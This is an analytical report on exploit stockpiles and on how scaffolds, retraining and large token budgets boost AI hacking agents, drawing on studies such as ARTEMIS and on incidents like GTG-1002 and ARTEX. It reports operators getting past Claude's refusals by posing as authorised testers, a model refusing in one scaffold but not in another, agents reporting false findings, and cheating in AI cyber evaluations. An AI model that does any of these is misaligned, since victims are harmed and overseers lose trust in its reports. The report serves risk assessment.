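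Ablon and Bogart analyzed 127 exploits that had a known discovery date and were either still secret or exposed by outsiders. A quarter were exposed within 1.51 years and half within 5.07 years, while a quarter stayed secret for more than 9.53 years. The survival curve never reached zero, so they extended it by assuming a constant risk of exposure, which gave an average lifetime of 6.9 years. The 95% confidence interval for the average is 5.39 to 8.84 years, but individual lifetimes vary much more widely.

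The analysis found no type of flaw, platform or exploit that survived significantly longer than the others, but with so few deaths it could easily have missed a real difference. Flaws in open-source and closed-source products had almost identical survival curves.

These lifetime estimates may be too high or too low. The analysts could not see flaws that another group had found and kept secret, or that a maker had patched without comment, so some exploits counted as "living" were probably dead. On the other hand, BUSBY withheld another 20 to 30 exploits because of current operations. Most of these were recent, and we don't know how long they lasted.

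A stock can also lose value without anyone discovering its flaws. Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that most of their exploits become useless because the product's code changes, and fewer because someone else finds the flaw. The survival analysis excluded the 21 exploits that code changes had made useless. The 6.9-year estimate therefore measures how long a flaw stays secret, and an exploit probably stays useful for less time against an up-to-date target.

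### How large a stock a team can build

BUSBY took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit after finding a usable flaw. It finished 71% of exploits within a month, but 10% took more than 90 days, and the slowest took 955. Finding the flaw took about another month on average, according to the developers RAND interviewed. Assuming a salary of $150,000 plus overheads, Ablon and Bogart estimated the labour cost of an exploit at about $30,000. This estimate excludes equipment and, more importantly, failed searches.

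If a group adds exploits at a steady rate, its stock eventually settles at the number added per year multiplied by their average life in years. BUSBY's 207 exploits over 14 years come to about 15 a year, which, with an average life of 6.9 years, gives a stock of roughly 100. The actual stock in 2016 was between 66 and 90, depending on how many of the uncertain cases were still alive. We would expect somewhat fewer than 100 because BUSBY started from nothing, lost some exploits to code changes and held back recent ones.

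The same approach gives a very crude estimate of the worldwide stock. The 21 BUSBY researchers in RAND's records were active for an average of 3.85 years and produced about 2.6 exploits each per year. The labour estimate above implies about seven, so failures and other work evidently take up much of their time. Experts told RAND that between 300 and 3,000 people worldwide worked at the highest skill level. If all of them were as productive as BUSBY's researchers and their exploits lasted as long, they would together hold roughly 5,000 to 50,000 working exploits.

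I would not put much weight on either number. Some of these people work for defenders and report what they find, different groups may hold the same flaw, and the headcount is a guess from 2017. But even the low end implies almost 800 new exploits a year, compared with the 90 exploited zero-days that Google counted in 2025, which suggests that detected zero-days are a small part of what exists. The comparison doesn't give a detection rate, because many exploits are never used. One development group told RAND that about half of its own went unused.

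### How often others find the same flaw

Ablon and Bogart also estimated the share of a stock that outsiders expose in a given period, assuming its owner regularly discards dead exploits. The median was 5.76% for one year and 0.87% for 90 days. Over the whole 14 years the share was about 40%, so a "collision rate" means little without the period it covers.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found higher rates of rediscovery in public records. They collected 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two separate parties had reported it, and 340 flaws (12.7%) met that definition. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android.

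Those are the corrected figures. The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* reported 15% to 20% from the first version, and some summaries still repeat that range. In *What You See Is What You Get*, Herr and Schneier (2017) later acknowledged two mistakes. Herr and colleagues explain in the revised paper that some of Chrome's apparent duplicates came from Google's automated testing system, and others from one person reporting the same flaw twice.

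If a fraction *r* of the remaining secret flaws is exposed each year, the share still secret after five years is (1 − *r*)⁵. The table applies this formula to each rate and adds the five-year share taken directly from RAND's survival analysis.

| Estimate | Yearly rate | Still secret after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart, median yearly rate | 5.76% | 74% |
| Ablon and Bogart, survival analysis | about 13.5% (implied by a 6.9-year average life) | about 50% |
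| Herr and colleagues, Chrome | 10.8% | 56% |
| Herr and colleagues, all products | 12.7% | 51% |
| Herr and colleagues, Android | 21.9% | 29% |

RAND's two results differ about as much as the headline figures of the two studies do. The 5.76% is a median across years, and it understates a typical exploit's risk over a long period because deaths were concentrated in some years. Its calculation also included exploits that the survival analysis left out, such as those that had died through code changes. The survival curve is the better guide over five years, and it suggests that about half of a stock would still be secret at the end of that period.

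The close match with the 51% from Herr and colleagues is partly luck, because their rates do not really compound. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. If the remaining flaws were harder to find and nobody ever found them again, 87% would still be secret after five years. However, few people report a flaw again once a patch is out, so Herr and colleagues could observe each flaw only until it was patched. Some of the flaws they counted as never rediscovered might have had a second finder if the patch had taken longer.

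The studies also measured different events. Ablon and Bogart checked whether flaws that skilled developers had chosen for attacks later became public. Herr and colleagues took flaws that people had reported to the makers and checked whether anyone else had reported them too. Many of those people were searching the same products for rewards, often with similar automated tools, which makes duplicates more likely.

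Severity may also explain part of the gap. Bugcrowd, a company that runs programmes that reward people for reporting flaws, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of its most severe flaws were rediscovered, compared with 28.1% of those one level down. Flaws good enough for a state to stockpile might be rediscovered even less often. Herr and colleagues' use of only open-source products is a less convincing explanation, because RAND's survival curves for open and closed code were similar.

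Neither study measured the overlap between two states' stocks, the figure a government would most like to know. Rival services may look for the same kinds of flaws in the same products, which would raise the overlap, but they may also stop searching a product once they have a few good exploits for it, which would lower it. The Shadow Brokers leak allows a very small check. Of five serious flaws in the leaked NSA tools, attackers had already used one and the product's maker had patched it, a rate of 20%. Herr and colleagues advise scepticism about this figure because the leak's coverage is unknown.

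The first version of the paper combined the rediscovery rates with an outside estimate of the NSA's stock of zero-days. It suggested that rediscovery of flaws kept by the US government might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. The revised version omits this estimate because no public research shows how government-held flaws differ from the rest.

### Capture–recapture

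Researchers can also estimate the total number of flaws from the overlap between two searches. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch carries the mark.

Suppose one team finds *n₁* flaws in a product, another finds *n₂*, and *m* flaws are on both lists. If the second team's search is independent of the first, the share of its flaws that the first team also found, *m* / *n₂*, should be close to the first team's share of all the flaws, *n₁* / *N*. Rearranging gives:

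N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

If the teams find 60 and 50 flaws with 6 in common, the estimate is 60 × 50 / 6 = 500. Together they know of 104 different flaws, so about 396 would remain unknown to both. With so few matches, the estimate is very sensitive to chance. Three matches would have given 1,000, and twelve 250. A standard correction for small samples, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1, lowers the estimate from 500 to about 443.

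The larger problem is that the formula assumes the two teams' finds are independent. Suppose a product has 1,000 flaws, but both teams search only the code that contains 200 of them. If the teams again find 60 and 50, they would have about 60 × 50 / 200 = 15 in common, and the formula would give 200, a fifth of the true number.

Researchers tend to search in the same places. Several told Ablon and Bogart that once someone publishes a flaw, many others search the surrounding code. Herr and colleagues similarly doubt that the discoveries in their data were fully independent, since people can see which products others have had success with. The error is reversed, and the estimate is too high, if two teams deliberately avoid searching the same places or use very different methods, because they would then have few flaws in common even if the total were small.

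The estimate also depends on how analysts decide whether two flaws are the same. Twenty-four of BUSBY's exploits used flaws very close in the code to ones that had become public, and nine of those exploits were still alive in 2016. Counting these similar flaws as matches would raise *m* and lower the estimate.

The method also needs both lists. Two allied services could compare theirs in secret, but an outsider has only the public one. *N* includes flaws that nobody has found yet, so even a perfect estimate would give only an upper limit on the number of flaws an attacker could be holding in that product.

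Measuring the overlap between different stocks would help with a long-running disagreement about whether flaws are plentiful or scarce. Ablon and Bogart cite Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote *Taking Stock*, as saying they are plentiful, and the security expert Dan Geer as saying they are scarce enough for the US government to buy up the market. If Schneier is right, reporting one flaw barely reduces an attacker's options. If Geer is right, a determined buyer could seriously deplete everyone's stocks. A small overlap would seem to favour Schneier's view, but Ablon and Bogart point out that it could also mean the flaws are very hard to find.

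### What exploit prices can show

Prices are a second indication of the size of hidden stocks, since plentiful exploits should be cheap. The most detailed figures in Ablon and Bogart's report date from about 2015 to 2017, so they don't show what a phone or browser exploit chain costs now. Most exploits sold to governments then went for $50,000 to $100,000, and some for up to $300,000. Complete iPhone chains cost more but rarely reached $1 million. Bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of flaws in their products, averaged a few hundred dollars on the large platforms, though Apple offered up to $200,000.

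The broker Zerodium published a price list, but these were advertised prices, and there may have been no sales at them. One research firm told RAND that it charged three to five times Zerodium's listed prices. Others said that developers and brokers commonly exaggerate their prices to anyone who might publish them, to push market prices up. A listed price could therefore be well below or well above what buyers pay.

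Dividing total spending by price gives an unreliable count of exploits because the published spending figures conflict. The press reported that the US government spent $25 million on exploits in 2013, which would buy 250 to 500 at $50,000 to $100,000 each. But a 2014 estimate cited by Ablon and Bogart put the entire government market at only $4 million to $10 million, or 40 to 200 exploits at the same prices. One buyer cannot have spent more than the whole market, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or cover something different.

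Even accurate spending figures would not show the size of a stock. Some sellers lease exploits, typically for two years, so a buyer may pay for the same one repeatedly. Several buyers may pay for one flaw, and a state with its own researchers can build a large stock while buying very little. Bought exploits may also die sooner. BUSBY bought nine from outsiders, and the seven that died had lasted less than a year and a half on average. The sample is tiny, but such short lives would make sense if the sellers had offered the same flaws elsewhere.

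A rising price is hard to interpret for similar reasons. Flaws may have become scarcer, demand may have grown, or the product may have changed. Early buyers often accepted a demonstration that an attack was possible, while later ones wanted a reliable exploit that worked on many versions. An attack on a phone can also require a chain of flaws. Operation Triangulation needed four zero-days, and each new layer of defence can add another flaw to the chain. The price of a chain can therefore rise even if each flaw is as easy to find as before.

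### Exploit lifetimes and AI bug hunting

RAND's data end in 2016 and those of Herr and colleagues in 2017, before AI models could do much of the work of finding flaws. Flaws probably stay secret for less time now. Ablon and Bogart cite a test in which fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes, found less than 2% of the flaws that researchers had planted. Private developers could therefore rely on finding deeper flaws by reading code, which is slow and takes rare skill. AI models can now read large amounts of code, and Claude Mythos Preview has found old flaws that earlier searches had missed.

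Under RAND's constant-risk model, an average life of 6.9 years means that about 48% of exploits stay secret for five years. If AI doubled the yearly risk of discovery, the average life would fall to about 3.5 years and the five-year share to 23%. If AI quadrupled the risk, only about 6% would stay secret for five years. These multipliers are illustrative, and the true one could be quite different for a heavily studied browser and an obscure industrial controller.

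Shorter lives would not necessarily mean smaller stocks, because attackers can also use AI to find flaws. If a service's exploits last half as long but it finds them twice as fast, its stock stays the same size. Shorter lives would hurt a group that bought a few exploits to use for years much more than a group that can keep replacing them. Flaws in products that no longer receive updates would also survive, however many people found them.

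A count of old flaws found by AI does not show how many were in somebody's stock, which only the holders know. Outsiders could repeat the study by Herr and colleagues on recent bug reports to see whether duplicates have become more common. A rise would be ambiguous, because if many researchers use the same few models, they may keep finding the same flaws and missing the same others. Capture–recapture would then underestimate how many flaws remain.

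## How much a custom agent adds to the same AI model

Private AI agents are easier to study than secret stocks of exploits, because researchers can build their own agent and compare it with a standard one running the same model. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) did this on a very small budget in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*. They argued that most safety tests measure an agent in a fixed form, but a real attacker would spend time and computing power improving it.

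### Improving an agent for less than $36

Wei and colleagues use a threat model (a set of assumptions about what an attacker has and can do) in which the attacker can retrain the AI model, rewrite its scaffold and use a limited amount of computation. The attacker gets no help from a stronger model or a human expert, so the agent can learn only from the results of its own attempts. Wei and colleagues excluded outside help partly because of debates about legal liability, since such help would make it unclear how much of the danger came from the model. Real attackers don't face this restriction and could presumably do better.

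Hacking suits this kind of self-improvement because an attacker can usually tell whether an attempt worked. The agent's owner can therefore keep the successes and discard the failures without an expert to grade them. Wei and colleagues tested five ways to use this feedback:

- Make repeated attempts, each starting from scratch, until one succeeds.
- Allow more rounds of action and response within each attempt.
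- Have the model read the record of a failed attempt and write advice for the next one (prompt refinement).
- Retrain the model on its own successful attempts at practice tasks (self-training).
- Have the model redesign the agent's working procedure, and keep the version that does best on practice tasks (workflow refinement).

Self-training and workflow refinement take place before the attack, so they can help even against a target that allows only one attempt.

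Wei and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an openly available model, in an existing scaffold for CTF tasks. They used three benchmarks, InterCode CTF, with 100 tasks from a contest for high school students; NYU CTF, with 200 from a university's annual contest; and Cybench. More attempts and more rounds raised the success rate on all three, with diminishing returns. They tested the other methods only on InterCode CTF, the easiest of the three. They removed ten broken tasks from it and divided the rest into 54 for practice and 36 for testing.

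They then compared all five methods on a budget of eight hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, which cost less than $36 at cloud prices. On average, the unimproved agent solved 58% of the 36 test tasks in a single attempt. The best method, prompt refinement, raised that rate by more than 40% in relative terms, to about 81% or higher, which is roughly eight more tasks.

The comparison favours the improved agent because the 58% comes from one attempt at each task, while the budget allowed up to 15 rounds of prompt refinement. Part of the gain therefore comes from trying again, so the 40% doesn't measure how much better the agent became at a single attempt. Prompt refinement did outperform plain repetition, so learning from failures also helped.

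The methods that run before an attack used a large share of the eight hours. Self-training took 7.1 hours, although the model improved on the test tasks after training on only 33 successful attempts. Training for longer made its solutions less varied, which reduced the benefit of making many attempts. Workflow refinement produced better procedures overall, but the results fluctuated widely from one version to the next.

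Self-training also requires the model's weights (the numerical values that training adjusts), which the developers of the strongest models do not release. In July 2026, AISI estimated that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An attacker who has not stolen a closed model's weights must therefore make up this gap through retraining before gaining any advantage over the best closed models.

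### What repeated attempts add

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time therefore has about a 64% chance of at least one success in twenty attempts. At $10 per attempt, one success would cost $200 on average, which a well-resourced actor could easily afford.

The attempts are often not independent, however, and a benchmark average can hide this. Suppose a model solves 5% of attempts across a whole benchmark. That average is consistent with very different results after twenty attempts at each task:

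| How the 5% average arises | Tasks solved at least once in 20 attempts |
|---|---|
| Every task has a 5% success rate | 64% |
| Half the tasks have a 10% success rate, the rest 0% | 44% |
| A tenth of the tasks have a 50% success rate, the rest 0% | 10% |
| A twentieth of the tasks have a 100% success rate, the rest 0% | 5% |

Putting an average score into the formula therefore gives the most optimistic figure for the attacker. Wei and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating the effect of repetition separately for each task and then averaging. If an agent succeeds in *c* out of *k₀* recorded runs, the chance that *k* of those runs, picked at random, include at least one success is:

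pass@k = 1 − C(k₀ − c, k) / C(k₀, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With two successes in twelve runs, for example, pass@3 is 1 − 120/220, or about 45%. Twelve runs are still too few to detect rare successes.

Wei and colleagues saw their agent get stuck repeating one command until it ran out of rounds. More rounds or a fresh start won't help much if the model keeps returning to the same idea. But in prompt refinement, each attempt uses what the previous ones revealed, so the attacker's success rate can rise as failures accumulate.

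The target may also change between attempts. A website might lock an account after several wrong passwords or block the attacker's address, which makes the next attempt harder. Wei and colleagues allow only one attempt against such targets. But an attacker who can afford a copy of the product the target uses can analyse it on their own computer, fail hundreds of times, and then use the working exploit once. A test that allows a single attempt may therefore be realistic for the final intrusion but much too strict for the research that precedes it.

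### Larger token budgets

An attacker can also let a single attempt run for much longer. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported experiments that gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt on AISI's private tasks. Irregular ran a parallel test on its own tasks with a limit of 1,000 turns. Recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI also gives a hypothetical example of a model whose success rate rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million.

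A large token budget is of little use without a scaffold that can manage it. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so AISI used a tool that replaced older parts of the record with a summary. The scaffold in the experiments by Wei and colleagues had nothing similar, and some of its attempts failed because the record became too long. The benefit also depends on the model, since older models in AISI's tests gained less from the extra tokens even with the same type of scaffold.

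At the 50-million-token limit, AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Most of Irregular's attempts cost up to $20, but attempts at a few of its hardest tasks cost nearly $100 each. Irregular proposes tracking the cost per success, the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeed. In both sets of tests, this figure first fell as the budget for each attempt grew, because very short attempts rarely succeed. It then rose as agents spent more tokens on attempts that had already gone wrong. An attacker who wants the cheapest break-in would therefore stop each attempt near the budget where the cost per success is lowest, but a state that badly wants one particular target would spend beyond it.

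AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a follow-up from the summer of 2026, estimates how the extra tokens change the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased this length from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours for the best models, and from about 40 minutes to 4 hours for another recent model. The 14-hour estimate is less certain because the longest tasks in AISI's suite take a human about 12 hours. Even so, an evaluator who stopped at 2.5 million tokens would have missed that the best models could complete tasks that take a human more than a working day.

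In the successful attempts that used the fewest tokens, token use also rises nearly in proportion to the time the task takes a person, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a real operation against a defended organisation is likely to be longer than any of these tasks.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the full paper behind the follow-up, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 71 CTF tasks, with five attempts at each task. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens, by at least one percentage point for every tenfold increase in the budget. By contrast, nearly doubling the budget on a well-known software engineering benchmark added only 0.3 percentage points. The cyber agents found out whether each answer they submitted was correct, so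 they knew when to keep trying. This feedback is reasonable for many kinds of hacking, because attackers can usually tell when they have broken in, but agents sometimes misjudge their success on a real network.

Some of the late successes may reflect cheating rather than hacking skill. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a longer attempt gives an agent more time to find a shortcut. The token-budget studies do not estimate how often this happened.

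### One long attempt or many short ones

An attacker with ten million tokens could make one long attempt or ten attempts of one million tokens each. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that each task tends to require a fairly specific number of tokens. If a task needs about five million, all ten short attempts will probably fail, while the long one may succeed. Average scores rise smoothly with budget because different tasks become solvable at different budgets. Many short attempts are therefore a poor substitute for testing with a large budget per attempt.

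McFadyen and colleagues found that parallel attempts helped most on question-and-answer tests and least on tasks in which the agent works step by step in a persistent environment. This comparison comes from other fields, because they used their cyber data only to study total budgets, but hacking a network is more like the step-by-step tasks.

The advantage of a long attempt may not last. In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), agents with budgets of up to 100 million tokens at first improved faster than repeated independent attempts would predict, but eventually gained no more than repetition would have given them. The experiments were not specific to hacking, and the point at which the advantage ends will vary with the model and the task. A well-resourced attacker could avoid choosing between length and repetition by running several long attempts, which cost only $10 to $60 each.

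### The ARTEMIS agent on a live network

CTF tasks show how an agent performs once someone has chosen its target. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) tested agents that had to choose their own targets on a large university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. The Stanford-led study compared ten paid professionals with six existing agents and ARTEMIS, a scaffold the team built for the study.

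ARTEMIS has a supervisor that plans the work and assigns tasks to other agents, each with instructions written for its task. A separate component tries to reproduce each finding before the system reports it. ARTEMIS also keeps notes and summarises its progress, so it can clear the model's working memory and continue for many hours.

Lin and colleagues scored participants on the difficulty and severity of the vulnerabilities they found, with more credit for exploiting a flaw than for confirming it. A version of ARTEMIS that used several models scored 95.2 and came second, behind a professional with 111.4. A version that used only OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 53.2, beating five of the ten professionals, one of them by 0.2 points.

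The version with GPT-5 is more useful for measuring the scaffold, because the team ran the same model in four other scaffolds:

| Scaffold running GPT-5 | Score on the live network | Valid findings out of all reported | How the run went |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | 53.2 | 6 of 11 | Ran for 16 hours, with the first 10 scored |
| Codex | 38.6 | 4 of 7 | Stopped in under 20 minutes |
| CyAgent | 19.4 | 4 of 5 | Stopped in just under 2 hours |
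| Incalmo | 0 | None | Stalled while exploring the network |
| MAPTA | 0 | None | Refused the task |

With the same model, ARTEMIS scored 38% more than Codex and almost three times as much as CyAgent. Some of this difference comes from persistence. Codex stopped on its own in under 20 minutes, and it is unknown what it would have found if repeatedly told to continue. Lin and colleagues saw the simpler agents lose track of the overall goal and report mostly what a scanner would find, while ARTEMIS exploited more difficult flaws.

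The scaffold also affected whether a model would do the work. GPT-5 refused in MAPTA and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused in Claude Code, but neither model refused in ARTEMIS. A refusal in one scaffold is therefore weak evidence that the model would refuse in another.

On Cybench, by contrast, ARTEMIS made almost no difference. GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the tasks with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a gap of about one task, which Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. They had not expected a real gain, because ARTEMIS adds no knowledge of hacking, only planning and coordination, and a CTF task on one machine requires little of those. This suggests that CTF benchmarks can seriously understate how much a custom scaffold adds to a real operation.

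The choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice of agent. The two versions of ARTEMIS differed by 42 points, while the best and worst GPT-5 agents that reported anything differed by 34. The better version of ARTEMIS used several supervising models, with Claude Sonnet 4 for the agents beneath them, so the gap reflects more than one change. Lin and colleagues ran each configuration only once on the network, and a second run could have ranked them differently.

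ARTEMIS failed mostly at recognising flaws rather than exploiting them. Lin and colleagues gave it hints of varying detail about four vulnerabilities that professionals had found and it had missed, and it then found each of them at least once. It had trouble with graphical interfaces and missed a serious flaw that 80% of the professionals found through one. It also reported some failed logins as successful, so the feedback that Wei and colleagues rely on is not always accurate. But ARTEMIS exploited an old server that the professionals gave up on because their web browsers would not open its page.

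The GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS cost $18.21 an hour and the stronger version $59, compared with about $60 for a professional. Counting only the ten scored hours, this comes to about $30 and $66 per valid finding. These figures exclude the labour of building and monitoring ARTEMIS. A state or a large criminal group could use the same scaffold against many targets, so the development cost per target would soon be negligible.

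The test was also easier than a real attack because the university's IT staff knew about it and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. ARTEMIS sometimes had eight agents working at once, which defenders trying to stop it would probably notice easily. On the other hand, ten hours is short for a security test, which usually takes one or two weeks, and an attacker could let the agents work for months.

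### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, compared systems that cost far more to develop. In the final in August 2025, seven teams entered systems that had to find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. Team Atlanta won with about 393 points, ahead of Trail of Bits with 219 and Theori with 211. DARPA reported that the seven systems together found 54 of the flaws the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software. The average cost was about $152 per task.

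The finalists had access to broadly the same commercial models, so the wide spread in scores suggests that the engineering around a model made a large difference. Much of that engineering was conventional. Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, combined language models with fuzzing and other established program analysis methods. But the scores are a poor measure of offensive capability because they also depended on patches, speed and accuracy, not just on finding flaws. Teams had to show that a flaw was real, but did not have to build an exploit that would work against a defended system.

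The $152 is also not directly comparable with AISI's $10 per attempt, because the DARPA systems searched large programs for flaws and wrote repairs, while an AISI agent solved a puzzle that someone had designed. Neither figure includes the salaries of the people who built the systems.

### Plain prompts and a general-purpose agent

Sperisen and colleagues succeeded with Claude Code and simple prompts, which suggests that much of this engineering may be unnecessary. RAND's own researchers ran the agent and intervened only when a process got stuck, although summaries sometimes describe the result as novices succeeding at complex attacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) was the earlier study with human participants, who worked with chatbots. RAND did not test whether a novice could do the same with Claude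 Code, though it is reasonable to infer that one could.

There is some evidence from real attacks, though. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes more than 1,000 agent sessions that researchers recovered from a compromised server. The attacker often gave only vague instructions, and Claude worked out which weaknesses to look for and wrote the code. The sessions show that a low-skilled person with standard agents could breach some real companies, but we can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many companies the attacker tried and failed to breach.

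Both cases involve a scaffold, even if the attacker did not build it. An attacker in 2024 would have had to assemble much of what Claude Code now provides. The two cases are good evidence that some attacks no longer need a custom scaffold, but they do not measure how much one would add.

### Whether better models make custom scaffolds less valuable

The difference between public and private scaffolds has probably narrowed most for simple attacks, such as short tasks with a known target. Many early scaffolds made up for specific weaknesses in models, such as forgetting earlier steps or repeating a failed command. Newer models have fewer of these weaknesses, and general-purpose agents now include many of the fixes. ARTEMIS itself took its task list, notes and summaries from programming agents. A criminal with little money can now get much of this for the price of a subscription.

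But benchmarks can exaggerate this narrowing. Suppose a custom scaffold raises an old model's score from 40% to 70% and a new model's score from 95% to 98%. The gain shrinks from 30 percentage points to 3, even though the scaffold eliminates half of the old model's failures and 60% of the new model's. Once a standard agent solves nearly every task, as Claude Code did in RAND's test, the benchmark cannot show whether a custom one would be better.

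A custom agent also cannot supply abilities that the model lacks. In *PACEbench*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) built an agent that worked through an attack in separate phases and tested it with seven models. None of them got past the firewalls protecting some of the targets, even with five attempts at each challenge. Those models are now old, and stronger ones may well succeed. If so, a custom agent would add more on such targets, because the model would have the abilities that the agent is meant to coordinate.

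Long operations fit this second pattern better than CTF tasks do. AISI found that newer models gain more from large token budgets, but an agent can use those budgets only if something organises its memory and keeps it working. The scaffold may become simpler, but the gap in results between a short standard test and a well-run long attempt grows. It is still hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the scaffold. Irregular attributes the recent improvement on its private tasks to frontier models with improved scaffolds, and AISI says it cannot separate the two contributions precisely.

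A well-resourced actor may also need a scaffold that can run many intrusions at once, use private exploits, or limit the agents' activity so that defenders do not notice them. These experiments hardly measured those abilities. A better model does not by itself provide the private tools or infrastructure, and real attackers have continued to build their own frameworks, including ARTEX and one built by a state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. For these actors, the main value of custom engineering will probably shift from improving the model's reasoning to connecting the model with their other tools and resources.

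Researchers could settle the question directly by running an old and a new model in both a standard and a custom scaffold, with the same budget, on a network whose defenders are trying to stop them. If the custom scaffold helped the new model less than the old one, its value would be shrinking. Lin and colleagues have published the code for ARTEMIS, so the main expense would be the network and the defenders.

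## Two attack frameworks seen in use, GTG-1002 and ARTEX

Attackers have already used AI agents against real organisations, and some details are public. Their targets had working defences, which most laboratory tests lack. But nobody controlled the conditions, and many failures left no public record, so what outsiders can learn about the AI depends on how each case came to light. Two attack frameworks allow a comparison between private and public tools. The group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 built one for its own use, and anyone could download the other, ARTEX, for free.

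### A private framework around Claude

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that GTG-1002, a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Claude Code for espionage against roughly 30 organisations. The group had built a framework that divided each intrusion into small tasks for several copies of Claude, which scanned networks, looked for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data they collected. The operators got around Claude's refusals partly by claiming to be authorised security testers. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded.

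Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work in GTG-1002's intrusions, with people stepping in only for a few important decisions. The estimate seems to refer to the share of hands-on steps. If it referred to working time instead, the same staff could run five to ten times as many intrusions. The share of steps is also a poor measure of skill, because an ordinary scanner that sends a million requests performs nearly every action in an intrusion. People still chose GTG-1002's targets and approved the main steps, and those decisions may have needed much of the expertise.

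The framework mostly ran publicly available security tools, with little custom malware. In a later analysis, Anthropic gave the campaign its maximum risk score of 100, even though the attackers used about as many techniques as actors it rated medium-risk. It scored the campaign higher because of how the attackers had used an agent to link the stages of the attack. Analysts who judge sophistication by counting techniques would therefore have underrated this campaign. The score is Anthropic's own, though, so it does not independently confirm the original report.

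Claude also reported false findings, such as passwords that did not work and public information presented as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results, which took up some of the time automation had saved.

Outside critics questioned the evidence more than the idea. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) points out that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as server addresses that other organisations can look for in their own records. Independent researchers disputed the account for that reason. Anthropic had also detected the campaign only by monitoring requests to its own model, so there was no second source to check the account against.

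Such provider logs record in great detail the attacker's instructions and the agent's failed and successful attempts. They are less reliable about what happened on the victim's network, because the provider sees it mainly through the agent's commands and reports. If an agent wrongly reports that it has broken in, a provider who relies on the log could make the same mistake.

Later cases have made the general claim more plausible. Check Point describes a single operator who used a similar design to compromise nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, and investigators recovered a forensic record. The case shows that such a framework can work, but it cannot confirm the 30 targets or the 80–90% figure, which still depend on Anthropic's account.

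### How ARTEX works

A developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX in July 2026 as a tool for authorised security tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (2026) describes its design. The operator defines the targets, and a model breaks the job into objectives that the system can check. Planner agents decide what to try, and worker agents carry it out with existing security tools. A reporter agent then writes up each finding with the steps needed to reproduce it.

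ARTEX keeps its memory in a database, which Black Engineer's *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* describes as two linked maps. One lists the target's servers, services and other assets. The other records every goal and step, and every weakness the agents found. The planner uses the second map to choose the next task, and the worker then updates both maps, which prompts the planner to choose again. This loop lets the work continue for days. Anyone who can read the database also has a nearly complete history of the operation.

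ARTEX has no AI model of its own. Operators connect it to a commercial service such as Claude or GPT, or to models such as DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi. Its performance therefore changes with the model, which also partly determines its limits. *ARTEX explained* (Shivam, 2026) reports that CERT-EU found that ARTEX has rules for staying within the authorised targets but does not technically enforce them.

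| | GTG-1002's framework | ARTEX |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Private | Free from July 2026, with many copies still circulating |
| Model | Claude | Almost any, most often DeepSeek's Flash models in the attacks seen |
| Tools | Mostly ordinary security tools | Mostly ordinary security tools |
| Human role | Choosing targets and approving key steps | Usually setting a goal and checking progress |
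| Main public evidence | One AI company's logs | Control panels, attackers' databases, decoys and victims' records |

ARTEX appeared about eight months after Anthropic's report, but that gap is a poor estimate of how far private frameworks are ahead of public ones. GTG-1002's framework was older than the report, and its builders may have improved it since. ARTEX was also not the first public framework. In testimony published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) in June, a witness described a suspected Chinese actor that was already using open-source tools, an agent with a memory system and a multi-agent testing framework together against Asian technology firms.

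### Who has used ARTEX

According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), the FBI warned in an alert on 13 November 2026 that various attackers had used ARTEX since at least August against banks, governments, defence firms, hospitals and others. In one financially motivated campaign against South Korean financial institutions, attackers took the personal information of about 67,000 people.

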